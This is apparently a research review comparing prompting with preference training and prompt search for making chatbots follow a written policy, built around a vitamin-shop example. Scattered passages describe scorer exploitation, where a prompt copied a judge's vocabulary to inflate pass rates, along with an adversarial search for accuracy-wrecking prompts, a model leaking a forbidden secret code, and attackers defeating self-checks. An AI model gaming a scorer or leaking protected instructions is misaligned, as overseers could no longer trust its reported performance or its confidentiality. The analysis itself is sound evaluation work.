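Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, reran the comparison on a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model. TPO beat DPO on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, 17.95 to 9.47, but not on a newer version of Arena-Hard, where it scored 6.0 to DPO's 6.3. All their scores were much lower than in the original study (the starting model got 22.0 on MATH-500 rather than 61.8), so the rerun is hard to interpret. On gpt-oss 20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, TPO made less difference. It raised the length-controlled score from 61.6 to 63.9 and XSTest from 84.5 to 86.0, and lowered MATH-500 from 96 to 95.

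TPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reward scores from round to round. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak ability to follow written criticism. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the exact-feedback study the same model was unusually good at revising drafts to a required length. It may revise well when told to "cut 20 words" but poorly when given a vague critique that it wrote itself.

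Mo's team improved this small model by having it compare several good candidates and combine their strengths. But their method may also favour longer answers. On Qwen-3-Plus, a stronger commercial model, it raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4 to 71.7 but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 65.1 to 57.6.

### When training is the cheaper option

Li and colleagues estimate that DPO training took 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations, and that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs per query. They conclude that TPO costs less than 0.01% as much as training (the figures actually give 0.013%). But this is like comparing the price of one taxi ride with the price of a car. The shop pays for training once and for TPO with every message, so training becomes cheaper after

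N = C_train / (c_TPO − c_reply)

messages, where C_train is the cost of training, c_TPO is the cost of a TPO reply and c_reply is the cost of an ordinary one.

If we ignore the compute for the ordinary reply, N is about 7,800. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token exchange takes about 0.14 PFLOPs, and including it raises N to about 7,950. At 4,096 tokens, the maximum length that Li's team assumed for TPO, N is about 8,300. The DPO estimate covers training, but the developer also has to generate the preference pairs. Sampling five 500-token replies to each of 64,000 messages would add about 22,000 PFLOPs and raise N to a little over 10,000.

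A shop with 1,000 messages a day would reach the lowest of these figures in eight days. After a year, TPO would have used about 47 times as much computation as the training run. Switching to a smaller model wouldn't change the break-even point much, because the computation for both methods falls roughly in proportion to model size. Using fewer training pairs would lower it, to about 620 messages if 5,000 pairs were enough for the shop's fairly narrow policy.

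TPO makes more sense for a policy that changes often or a model that gets little use, because N applies separately to each version of the policy. It also works on models that the shop can't train. However, both methods need a new way of scoring replies when the policy changes. TPO is also slow, because two rounds take seven steps that must run one after another, and the customer has to wait for all of them.

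### Searching for a better prompt

Automatic prompt search avoids most of the cost per message because it revises the prompt once and then uses it for every customer. The best-known recent method is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It tries a prompt on three training examples, then shows a language model the outputs, scores and written feedback and asks it to rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and keeps it as a possible starting point for further changes. To avoid getting stuck, GEPA picks its next starting point from the prompts that did best on at least one validation example, rather than always using the one with the best average.

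Agrawal's team compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at an example) per task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
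| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding personal details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following output constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer rollouts, but it also had more feedback. GRPO learned only from a number, while GEPA also used explanations, such as which documents the system had failed to find. The ability to use explanations is an advantage of revising text, since GRPO has no direct way to use them. But because the feedback differed, the results don't show which method makes better use of the same information.

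The largest gains were on the two document-retrieval tasks. The original prompt for one step of HotpotQA only asked for a search query based on a question and a summary, while GEPA's version explained in detail what to search for. A developer who has already written out their policy has less to gain. Huang's team similarly found that self-correction helped most when the first prompt had left out a requirement.

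Most of these tasks measure accuracy rather than adherence. IFBench comes closer to measuring adherence, with constraints such as answering only yes or no, and GEPA's gain on it was equivalent to about five of the 294 test cases. That may understate the gain for the shop, because the test used constraints that hadn't appeared during the search, whereas the shop's rules would stay the same. PUPA is probably the best analogy, because the system has to give a useful answer while withholding personal details from an outside model, much as the shop's assistant has to give the dose and withhold advice. GEPA gained 11 points on PUPA and GRPO gained 6, but the score combines answer quality with leaks of personal details, so it isn't an adherence rate.

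Prompt search can also make a model worse at following instructions. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2 on IFBench, nearly 9 points below the original prompt. Always building on the prompt with the best average score gave 30.4, which is also below the original.

### A comparison with DPO

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared prompt search with DPO on two models and five benchmarks, averaging each score over three sampling runs. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt search method GEPA averaged 43.0, DPO 40.0 and a basic prompt 41.4. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GEPA averaged 21.3, DPO 21.0 and the basic prompt 19.4.

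The IFBench results were mixed:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| MIPROv2 (searches for instructions and examples) | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| GEPA | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 36.8 |

This is a weak test of preference training. DPO had only 150 training questions with four sampled answers each, while GEPA's budget allowed up to 9,000 scored answers on most tasks just for choosing between prompts. Zhou and Cheng note that they didn't equalise the costs. The results still suggest that, with a small set of questions, neither method reliably improves instruction following.

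Preference judgements can guide prompt search as well as training. *PrefPO* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to choose between prompts, and it scored slightly higher on average than GEPA and MIPROv2 across nine tasks.

### Moving a prompt, or attacking with one

A developer can try a new prompt on another model straight away, but the weight changes from training usually can't move to a model of a different design. The prompts that Agrawal and colleagues found for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Most of the benefit transferred, but the average depends heavily on HotpotQA, where the gain was 27.7 points. On IFBench the gain was only 2 points.

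They also ran GEPA in reverse to look for a prompt that described the task correctly but hurt performance. The search found one that added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to ordinary instructions for maths problems. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most replies with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer. A shop could use the same kind of search to estimate adherence under the worst wording, which a handful of paraphrases might miss.

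### Rewriting each customer's message

*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BPO, a method that rewrites the user's message rather than the developer's prompt. The team took about 14,000 messages, each with a good and a bad reply, and had ChatGPT rewrite each message to ask for whatever made the good reply better. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite new messages in the same way. BPO therefore involves training, but of a separate model that can work with any chatbot.

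The BPO paper tested the method on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. Against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, BPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 13.8 points on the 7B model and 7.9 on the 13B model. Against DPO it nearly tied, with margins of 0.2 and 0.9 points. Combining BPO with DPO beat DPO alone by 12.8 and 11.2 points, so here too the two uses of feedback worked best together.

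The same rewriter improved GPT-4's margin by 10.1 points and Claude 2's by 8.8 without further training. The preference data mattered a lot. When ChatGPT rewrote messages without it, GPT-3.5's margin improved by only 4.6 points, compared with 22.0 with BPO.

These tests measured general preference, and Cheng's team say BPO makes replies more comprehensive, so length may again explain some of the gains. Comprehensive replies could also be bad for the shop. If the rewriter turns "Can I take it with my pills?" into a request for a detailed explanation of drug interactions, a breach becomes more likely. The rewriter also sometimes altered text it should have left alone, such as a passage the user wanted summarised.

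### Learning a list of rules

A long prompt written by a search program can be hard to check. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to a list of separate rules. One model applies the current list to some examples, another looks at the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and others write the change. The program keeps the change only if the score improves. The lists had about nine rules on average, many of them about what to mark and what not to mark. A shop could easily read and correct such a list.

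The main task was to find private information in legal, medical and financial documents with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Results were scored by F1, which combines the share of private phrases the model finds with the share of phrases it marks that are actually private. With the 14B model on legal documents, MAC scored 67.3 and GEPA 50.1, though GEPA was limited to 480 evaluations, far fewer than in the GEPA paper.

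Thareja and colleagues describe MAC as comparable to supervised fine-tuning. Their results for the 3B model on legal documents don't support this:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| MAC | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 39.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.6 |
| MAC+ | 59.0 |

MAC+ matched fine-tuning, but it also fine-tunes the models that apply and write the rules, using outputs from the 14B model. Its 2.4-point lead means little because there were only 16 test documents. Plain MAC's score for the 3B model on financial documents was 30.1 in one of the paper's comparisons and 13.8 in another. For a small model, training was probably the better use of the feedback, even though a list of rules is readable.

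### When the scorer is wrong

TPO and prompt search can exploit a scorer's mistakes, just as training can. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an invented model that has five possible outputs. The scorer gives its top mark to a poor output that the model produces once in 200 attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several samples raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1. With many more samples, quality falls towards 0.10, because the samples almost always include the poor output, which is then chosen.

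Roughly the same arithmetic applies to TPO. If one candidate in 200 breaches the policy in a way that earns the top score, a set of 15 independent candidates has about a 7% chance of including at least one. Li's team also tried five rounds with 20 candidates each, 120 in all, which would raise that chance to about 45%. That setting gave the starting model its best AlpacaEval 2 scores, but developers with an unreliable reward model might do better with fewer candidates.

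With TPO, exploiting such a mistake spoils one reply, whereas a bad prompt affects every customer until somebody replaces it. Wahi describes a prompt from a real product that raised a judge's pass rate for written explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system became no more precise at its actual job of identifying defects. A developer can find and delete such a line in a prompt, which isn't possible with weights. But even a short, harmless-looking instruction can have effects that are hard to predict, so the prompt still needs to be tested with a different judge.

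Developers can also use prompt search to improve training. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts that help a model solve problems it usually fails, then includes the results in the model's GRPO training. The trained model did better on validation questions than one trained with GRPO alone, which suggests that training moved some of the prompts' benefit into the weights.

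## Which follows a written policy more closely, a prompted or a trained model?

To find out whether prompting or training makes a model follow a particular policy more closely, researchers have to write the policy down, put it in the prompt of one copy of the model, train another copy on it, and send both the same messages, because tests of general quality can't show this. Experiments rarely match this design exactly. In some, researchers train a model to follow whatever policy is in its prompt, and in others they train it on one policy and then leave that policy out of the prompt.

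### Training a model to read its policy

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) aims for a single model that can serve organisations with very different rules. Each organisation describes its policy in ordinary language, and the description goes into the system prompt. A games studio, for example, might permit bloody fight scenes but not severed limbs.

The test messages ask for content the policy allows, content it forbids, or a mixture. A judge gives each reply a helpfulness rating h between 0 and 1 and a compliance mark f, which is 1 if the reply follows the policy and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average of h × f. A helpful reply that follows the policy adds to the score, a helpful reply that breaks the policy subtracts from it, and a refusal counts as zero.

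Suppose 80% of the vitamin shop's messages are about products, 10% are medical and 10% are mixed. An assistant that handles every message correctly scores 0.90, because correct refusals earn nothing, and one that refuses everything scores 0. An assistant that answers everything, including the medical questions, scores 0.60, slightly more than the 0.58 for one that never gives medical advice but wrongly refuses 40% of product questions. The score is a sensible summary, but a breach loses only as many points as a good answer earns.

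To make training data, Zhang and Elgohary's team took about 40,000 messages and paired each with several policies, some that permitted the request and some that didn't. The right reply could therefore change with the policy, so the model couldn't do well just by learning which messages to refuse. GPT-4o models wrote candidate replies, and a model judge gave each one penalty points. The penalty was large for forbidden content, medium for failing to answer, and small for risky but permitted content. This produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse replies for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then DPO.

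The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,200 test messages, with GPT-4o as the judge. "New" policies involve kinds of risk, such as weapons and drugs, that the team left out of training.

| Version | Score | Helpful and compliant | Helpful breach | Score, new policies | Helpful breach, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 2.9% |
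| Policy and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| After SFT | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the score, and much of the benefit carried over to new policies. SFT alone made the model much more willing to answer, including when it shouldn't. DPO, which also used the rejected replies, then removed most of those breaches without making the model less helpful.

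However, the trained model still had the policy in its prompt. The experiment compares a model trained to follow written policies with one that had only its developer's general training, so it isn't evidence that the shop could delete its system prompt. Because the policy is in the prompt, a customer of the trained model can change the policy without retraining.

More examples in the prompt didn't close the gap. The gains levelled off at about 15 examples, much as they had at around ten in the tests of general chat. Five examples lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.264 to 0.232, mostly because the model gave fewer helpful replies.

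### More answers, more breaches

The prompted Llama followed the restrictions better than the trained one. About 2% of its replies were helpful but broke the restrictions, compared with 5.2% for the trained model. The prompted model scored worse because it so often refused or gave unhelpful replies.

Whether training was an improvement therefore depends on how much harm a breach does. If all helpful replies count as equally helpful, the trained Llama is better than the one prompted with five examples unless a breach does more than about seven times as much harm as a helpful reply does good. For new policies, the threshold is about 4.5 times. A shop might well decide that giving bad advice about blood-pressure pills is more than seven times as bad as leaving a question about tablet sizes unanswered.

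The trade-off is starker for GPT-4o. Zhang and Elgohary's team could not use DPO on it because outside customers could fine-tune it only with SFT. SFT raised its score from 0.264 to 0.361, but helpful breaches rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. The prompted model is therefore the better choice if a breach is more than about twice as bad as a good answer is good.

The team also had models check their own replies and replace any that seemed to break the policy with a refusal. For the trained Llama, this reduced helpful breaches from 5.2% to 3.0% and helpful compliant replies from 52.0% to 45.5%. Its score fell to 0.368, but a cautious developer may prefer this result, because the prompted model would now come out ahead only if a breach were more than about 14 times as bad as a good answer is good. The same check did little for the prompted model. Even a perfect filter raised its score only from 0.182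 to 0.201, because a filter can't turn a refusal into an answer.

In a smaller test, people judged replies to 40 messages for each of five realistic policies. The trained Llama gave helpful replies that followed the policy for 77.0% of the messages, and helpful replies that broke it for 8.0%. For the prompted model, which was given five handwritten examples, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. One policy, for a publisher, forbade alcohol. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the prompted model wrote about cold beer and wine, while the trained model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea. The test favours training, though, because the prompted model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received only SFT. Both models had the most trouble with mixed requests, which made up only 21 of the 200 messages.

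### Taking the policy out of the prompt

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two more directly. The researchers gave one copy of a model the full policy document and trained another copy to need only a short label identifying the policy. The documents set rules for completing tasks with software tools, much as an airline's rules determine a baggage fee. The researchers could make a policy harder to follow by nesting its conditions more deeply ("if the customer is a member, then if the flight is international...").

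Training first used paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated cases, and then up to 30,000 worked examples. The training was supervised and used no preference pairs. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly with the largest training set.

| Depth of conditions | Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | Qwen2.5-32B, trained | Qwen3-32B, prompted | Qwen3-32B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
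| 1 | 7% | 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 90% | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 1% | 85% | 53% | 47% |

For Qwen2.5, the prompt was nearly useless and training worked very well. For Qwen3, a newer model of the same size, the prompt worked slightly better than training at every depth. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have been wrong about which method worked better on the other.

Oddly, the trained Qwen3 did much worse than the trained Qwen2.5, possibly because the handwritten reasoning in the examples displaced better reasoning that Qwen3 already used. The results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

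Training needed a lot of data, too. When trained on 1,000 worked examples instead of 30,000, Qwen3 completed only 16% of the hardest tasks. On τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, Liu and Wang's team had just 282 examples to train on. Qwen3 completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5% after SFT alone and 28.7% after both stages of training.

Prompting had the clearest advantage when the rules changed. On the hardest policy, the prompted Qwen3 completed 53% of tasks. A Qwen3 trained on the old rules completed 25% when new instructions overrode part of the policy, and 5% when they replaced all of it. If the shop trained its policy into the model and later decided to allow general advice about sleep, adding a line to the prompt might not override the old rule.

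Training does shorten the input, by up to 97.3% in these tests. That matters if, as Liu and Wang's team report, some companies' policy prompts run to about 50,000 tokens.

### A reminder, or training on reminded answers

Sometimes the rule comes from the user. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a test in which a user mentions a preference, talks about other things, then asks a question whose obvious answer would ignore that preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz might ask what to do in New Orleans.

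Models did badly when left to themselves, but adding one sentence that told them to consider the user's preferences often made a huge difference. These are the results for restaurant recommendations after ten turns of unrelated conversation:

| Model | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% |

Comparing a trained Gemini with the 7% figure would overstate the benefit of training, because a one-sentence reminder could produce most of the same improvement. The reminder also worked better than more elaborate prompts, including one that had the model criticise and revise its answer. But after 300 turns, Gemini followed the preference only 5% of the time even with the reminder, while o1-preview still followed it 98% of the time.

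Zhao and Hong's team then trained Mistral-7B on answers it had written with the reminder and no unrelated conversation in between. For training, they removed the reminder and inserted up to ten unrelated turns. On topics left out of this training, the trained model beat all the prompting methods and a system that searched the conversation for relevant messages and added them to the prompt. Training on gaps of up to ten turns also helped with gaps of up to 70.

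This is good evidence that a small model can learn to apply a stated preference without a reminder. But the team trained only Mistral, so it isn't clear how much training would have helped o1-preview, which was already at 98% with the reminder.

### Turning a few examples into preference pairs

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, found a way to do preference training with fewer than ten good replies. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model briefly on these examples. It then has the model answer the same requests, treats each human example as better than the model's answers, and applies DPO to the resulting pairs. The model writes new answers as it changes, and these are used to make new pairs. A smaller share of the pairs rank the model's later answers above its earlier ones.

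Shaikh and Lam's team tested whether Mistral 7B could imitate particular authors' emails and articles. DITTO's average win rate was 33.4 percentage points higher than that of the same model with the examples in its prompt, and 11 points higher than supervised fine-tuning's. It also beat GPT-4 with examples in its prompt by 18 points. In a study with 16 people, the examples were emails that GPT-4 had drafted and the participants had edited. DITTO's win rate was 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written.

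So a few examples can work much better as training data than in a prompt, at least for teaching writing style. Earlier tests of general chat found prompting and fine-tuning about equally good with so few examples, but those tests used SFT and didn't ask the model to imitate a particular person's style. Style is also hard to describe, which puts a written prompt at a disadvantage.

DITTO may suit a behaviour policy less well. It assumes that the human example is better than whatever the model writes, which is reasonable when the goal is to sound like one person. But if the shop's assistant already follows the policy in 80% of its replies, most of DITTO's pairs would rank one compliant reply above another. Those pairs would teach the model to write like the shop's owner, and only the remaining 20% would teach it the policy on medical advice. The shop could fix this by checking the model's replies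 first and using only those that breach the policy as rejected answers.

### A few sentences against 400 worked answers

Some of the evidence for training comes from comparisons with weak prompts. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to make GPT-4o play economic games either selfishly or morally. They prompted one version with a few sentences describing the character and trained another using supervised fine-tuning on 400 examples with step-by-step calculations, all from the prisoner's dilemma.

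In one version of that game, two players who cooperate get 45 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10, and if both defect they get 15 each. The second player sees the first player's move. A selfish second player should always defect, because that earns 90 instead of 45 if the first player cooperated and 15 instead of 10 if the first player defected. Lu and Dhanda's team also used a trust game, where the second player can return some money or keep it all, and an ultimatum game, where rejecting an unequal offer leaves both players with almost nothing.

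The next table compares the selfish versions of GPT-4o with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It received only the standard instructions to maximise its points, without the character description or the extra training.

| Second player's choice | Selfish answer | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-4o, trained | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Cooperate with a defector | 0% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
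| Return money in the trust game | 0% | 97% | 55% | 0% |
| Accept an unequal offer | 100% | 95% | 56% | 100% |

Training worked perfectly for the second player in the game it covered, but only partly in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, training made GPT-4o less selfish than prompting did. The trained model always rejected the most unequal offer, although accepting would have earned it more. It also always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, even though, in the version above, it would have expected about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting, by its stated guesses about the other player.

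The prompted and trained moral versions of GPT-4o barely differed on average. The prompted version cooperated with cooperators 99% of the time and accepted 52% of unequal offers, compared with 89% and 49% for the trained version. However, the trained version responded more to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which was part of the aim.

Lu and Dhanda's team concluded that simple prompts change a model's surface behaviour without teaching it the logic behind that behaviour. They acknowledge that a more detailed prompt might work, but argue that this would mean writing the decision rules into the prompt. That would be acceptable to a developer who just wants the model to follow the rules. The prompt they tested contained no formula and no worked examples, and a limit of 20 characters per answer left GPT-4o no room to write out its reasoning.

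The wording of the standard instructions also had a large effect. GPT-4o cooperated with defectors 95% of the time when given the text originally written for human participants, but only 2% of the time when given a version adapted for language models. Because wording can change the result this much, testing a single prompt can't show what prompting can do.

### Changes that nobody requested

A model can follow a rule and still get worse in other ways, so a fair comparison has to measure more than whether it follows the rule. Chang and colleagues made this kind of broader measurement for text rewriting. In their main tests, more detailed prompts helped Llama-3.1-8B change a text by about the right amount, but it still altered things it should have left alone, even when told not to change anything else.

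They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a simpler task with two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality. The reward came from formulas that measure the text, so this wasn't preference training. "Overall error" below is the distance between the requested result and the actual one, and "side effects" is the share of the change in a direction nobody asked for.

| Version | Overall error | Error in the requested change | Side effects |
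|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Prompted, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A single reply from the trained model was better overall than the best of 128 replies from the original model, but its side effects were slightly worse. The side-effect comparison unfairly favours the original model because it copied the text in 13.2% of cases, which avoids side effects without doing the task.

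Before training, the model had more side effects on unusual combinations, such as making a text harder to read but less formal, than on usual ones. Chang and colleagues report that training nearly closed this gap, from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap narrowed mainly because side effects on the usual requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while on the unusual ones they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

When Chang's team rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, it nearly eliminated them but became much worse at making the requested change. A shop that rewarded its assistant only for avoiding medical advice could similarly expect fewer breaches but worse answers about products.

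### Recent models with the policy in the prompt

The models in these comparisons are mostly small or old, and stronger ones follow written policies better. The recent test closest to the shop's problem is the study of fictional companies, in which Liu and colleagues put each policy in the prompts of nine models from late 2025 and 2026. They didn't train any of the models, so their results show only how well models follow a policy given in a prompt.

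When a message called for answering one part and omitting another, GPT-5.5 made errors in 13.2% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 46.4%. All nine models had more trouble with rules that require a step before the answer, such as checking something with the customer, and they often answered too early. Liu's team also sent 90 messages to the live chatbots of three American cities, which mishandled 44.

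These error rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the messages. Two of the chatbot models made errors on only 4.0% of the test messages that a language model planned from the policy text alone, but on 31.9% of those produced by the full method, which looks for rules that are likely to conflict. A shop that asks a chatbot to invent test questions could easily conclude that its prompt is nearly reliable.

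Testers also have to look at how a model declines. CoCoNot, a 2024 benchmark by Brahman and colleagues, covers when a chatbot shouldn't comply with a request. Liu's team cite it among the studies showing that checking for forbidden content isn't enough, because the right reply might be a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal.

Models trained by the company that wrote the policy don't necessarily follow it better either. *BMMS* (2026) tested models on the strictest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the same pressure, GPT-4o violated 41.5% of these rules and a later OpenAI model violated 31.7%, while two Claude models violated 22.0% and 23.2%. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since it released GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model's general ability to follow rules can apparently matter more than whether its developer wrote them.

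### The case for the prompt

The best argument for prompting is that strong models have already had the training that matters. Their developers have taught them to follow instructions in general, which helps them follow a policy in the prompt without further training. Prompting Qwen3 worked as well as or better than training on 30,000 examples. If the trend from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 continues, training on a particular policy will add less and less.

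A prompt is also much easier to inspect and correct than a model's weights. Zhang and Elgohary's method keeps this advantage because the policy stays in the prompt, but it requires building the 122,000 pairs first.

Bad prompts don't explain every case in which the trained model did better. Qwen2.5's prompt contained the entire policy, and the model still failed almost every task. The prompted Llama also had the full policy, along with relevant examples, although finding a better prompt seems to have received much less effort than the training data. The comparisons clearly unfair to prompting are those that use the selfish GPT-4o, with its short description and 20-character answers, or the PrefEval scores without a reminder. The prompts written by DITTO's participants fairly represent what ordinary users manage, but they are a poor guide to what a developer could do with a week of testing.

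*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) proposes a sensible way to avoid such arguments. A team writes the specification and the tests first, then treats a prompted model and a fine-tuned one as two ways of meeting the same specification. The shop should give the prompted version the full policy, an example of each kind of message and room to reason. It should test the trained version both with and without the policy in its prompt, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model has learned the policy or has only become better at following it when it's in the prompt.

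## Which lasts through long conversations, conflicting instructions and later training?

A model that follows a policy on single messages can still break it late in a long conversation, when a customer argues against it, or after the developer trains the model on something else. The first two are the main risks for a prompted policy, because the other text the model reads can outweigh the prompt. Both risks also apply to a trained policy, which later training can weaken as well.

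### Why a prompt fades

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several explanations for why models gradually abandon a role that a prompt has given them. One concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. If token i has score s_i, its share of the attention is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The shares add up to 1, so a system prompt tends to lose some of its share as the conversation grows. Suppose the vitamin shop's prompt has 300 tokens and the conversation after it has 4,000. If every token had the same score, the prompt would get 7% of the attention. To get half, its tokens would need scores about 2.6 higher than the rest. Training can teach a model to give a system prompt higher scores, which may be why some models keep to a policy for much longer than others. (A real model does this calculation many times with different scores,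 so no single share determines the reply.)

Models also tend to return to their default behaviour, and their training has usually rewarded agreeable replies. Both make a model more likely to break the shop's rule on medical advice, because its default is to be helpful and the customer wants an answer.

The model's own replies can add to the problem. In *IHDec* (2026), system instructions lost the most influence in conversations where the user had contradicted them twice, apparently because the earlier replies already used the format the user wanted. In the odds formula for few-shot prompting, each such reply counts as another example of an assistant ignoring its system prompt.

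### Drift over many turns

The declines of up to 12% over 50 turns mentioned earlier are for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models in *SEQUOR*. Average accuracy across all the models fell by 26% with one constraint, 38% with three constraints set at the start, and 63% when the user added constraints one at a time. Gemini's accuracy fell by 40% in that last condition. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. The age of an instruction therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

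These constraints came from the user rather than a system prompt, and they never numbered more than three, far fewer than a real company's policy contains. In a separate check, the model judge wrongly rejected about 12% of compliant replies, so true adherence was probably somewhat higher than measured.

Repeating the rules can help. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns, while GPT-4.1 kept to it. Restating the constraints on the fourth turn made Llama comply again immediately.

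In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) found a much steeper decline when they put harmless exchanges between a system rule and a request to break it. The rule told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the final message asked for French. The model followed the rule 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange and never after eight. Yet when asked directly, it identified both the conflict and its own breach nearly every time.

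Self-correction should work here, since the model can identify the problem when asked. Kariyappa and Suh tried two versions. In one, a second copy of the model checks each new message for a conflict while the first copy writes the reply. In the other, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if necessary, which adds a step to every reply. The better version removed 81 to 99% of ordinary rule breaches by Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. When attackers adapted to the check, the reduction for GPT-5.3 was only 45%.

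Checking the draft also catches breaches that don't show in the model's reasoning. In one test, the system prompt forbade a model from revealing a secret code. The model noted the rule in its reasoning, but then included the secret code when it summarised its instructions as pseudocode.

### When the customer disagrees

Developers usually want their own instructions to take priority over a user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version of this "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the model's maker first, then the developer, the user, and finally text from tools such as a search engine. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and C_i the set that the instructions at level i allow. Going down the order,

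B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that leaves any replies, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

The model should answer in Spanish if a customer asks it to, because it can do so and still follow the shop's policy. But if the customer asks whether magnesium is safe with blood-pressure pills, the model should disregard the request, because any answer would break the policy.

Applying this rule to whole messages causes a problem with the shop's mixed questions. No compliant reply can both give the dose and advise on the pills, so the model would disregard the entire message, including the part it should answer. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead applies the rule to parts of a message, so the model rejects the conflicting part and still helps with the rest.

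Models vary a lot in how well they follow such a ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on single user messages that conflicted with a system prompt. Average compliance was 84.6%, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen3 235B at 60.4%. Without a conflict, the average was 96.6%. Models complied most with limits on topics and opinions (93.8%) and much less with a ban on using any tools (53.2%). The first result is encouraging for the shop, whose rule is about topics, though mixed questions are probably harder than most of these tests.

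The wording of the rule made a large difference. Compliance averaged 78.3% when the prompt only stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Those few added lines removed more than two-thirds of the breaches. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but a reply then had to contain the exact refusal as well as follow the rule. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% with this addition, so a scripted refusal is worth requiring only when the exact wording matters.

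*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stating the order of priority in the prompt helps little. This may not conflict with the finding of McCauley and colleagues, who attached their warning to a particular rule and tested newer models. A general statement that the system outranks the user leaves the model to work out when this applies.

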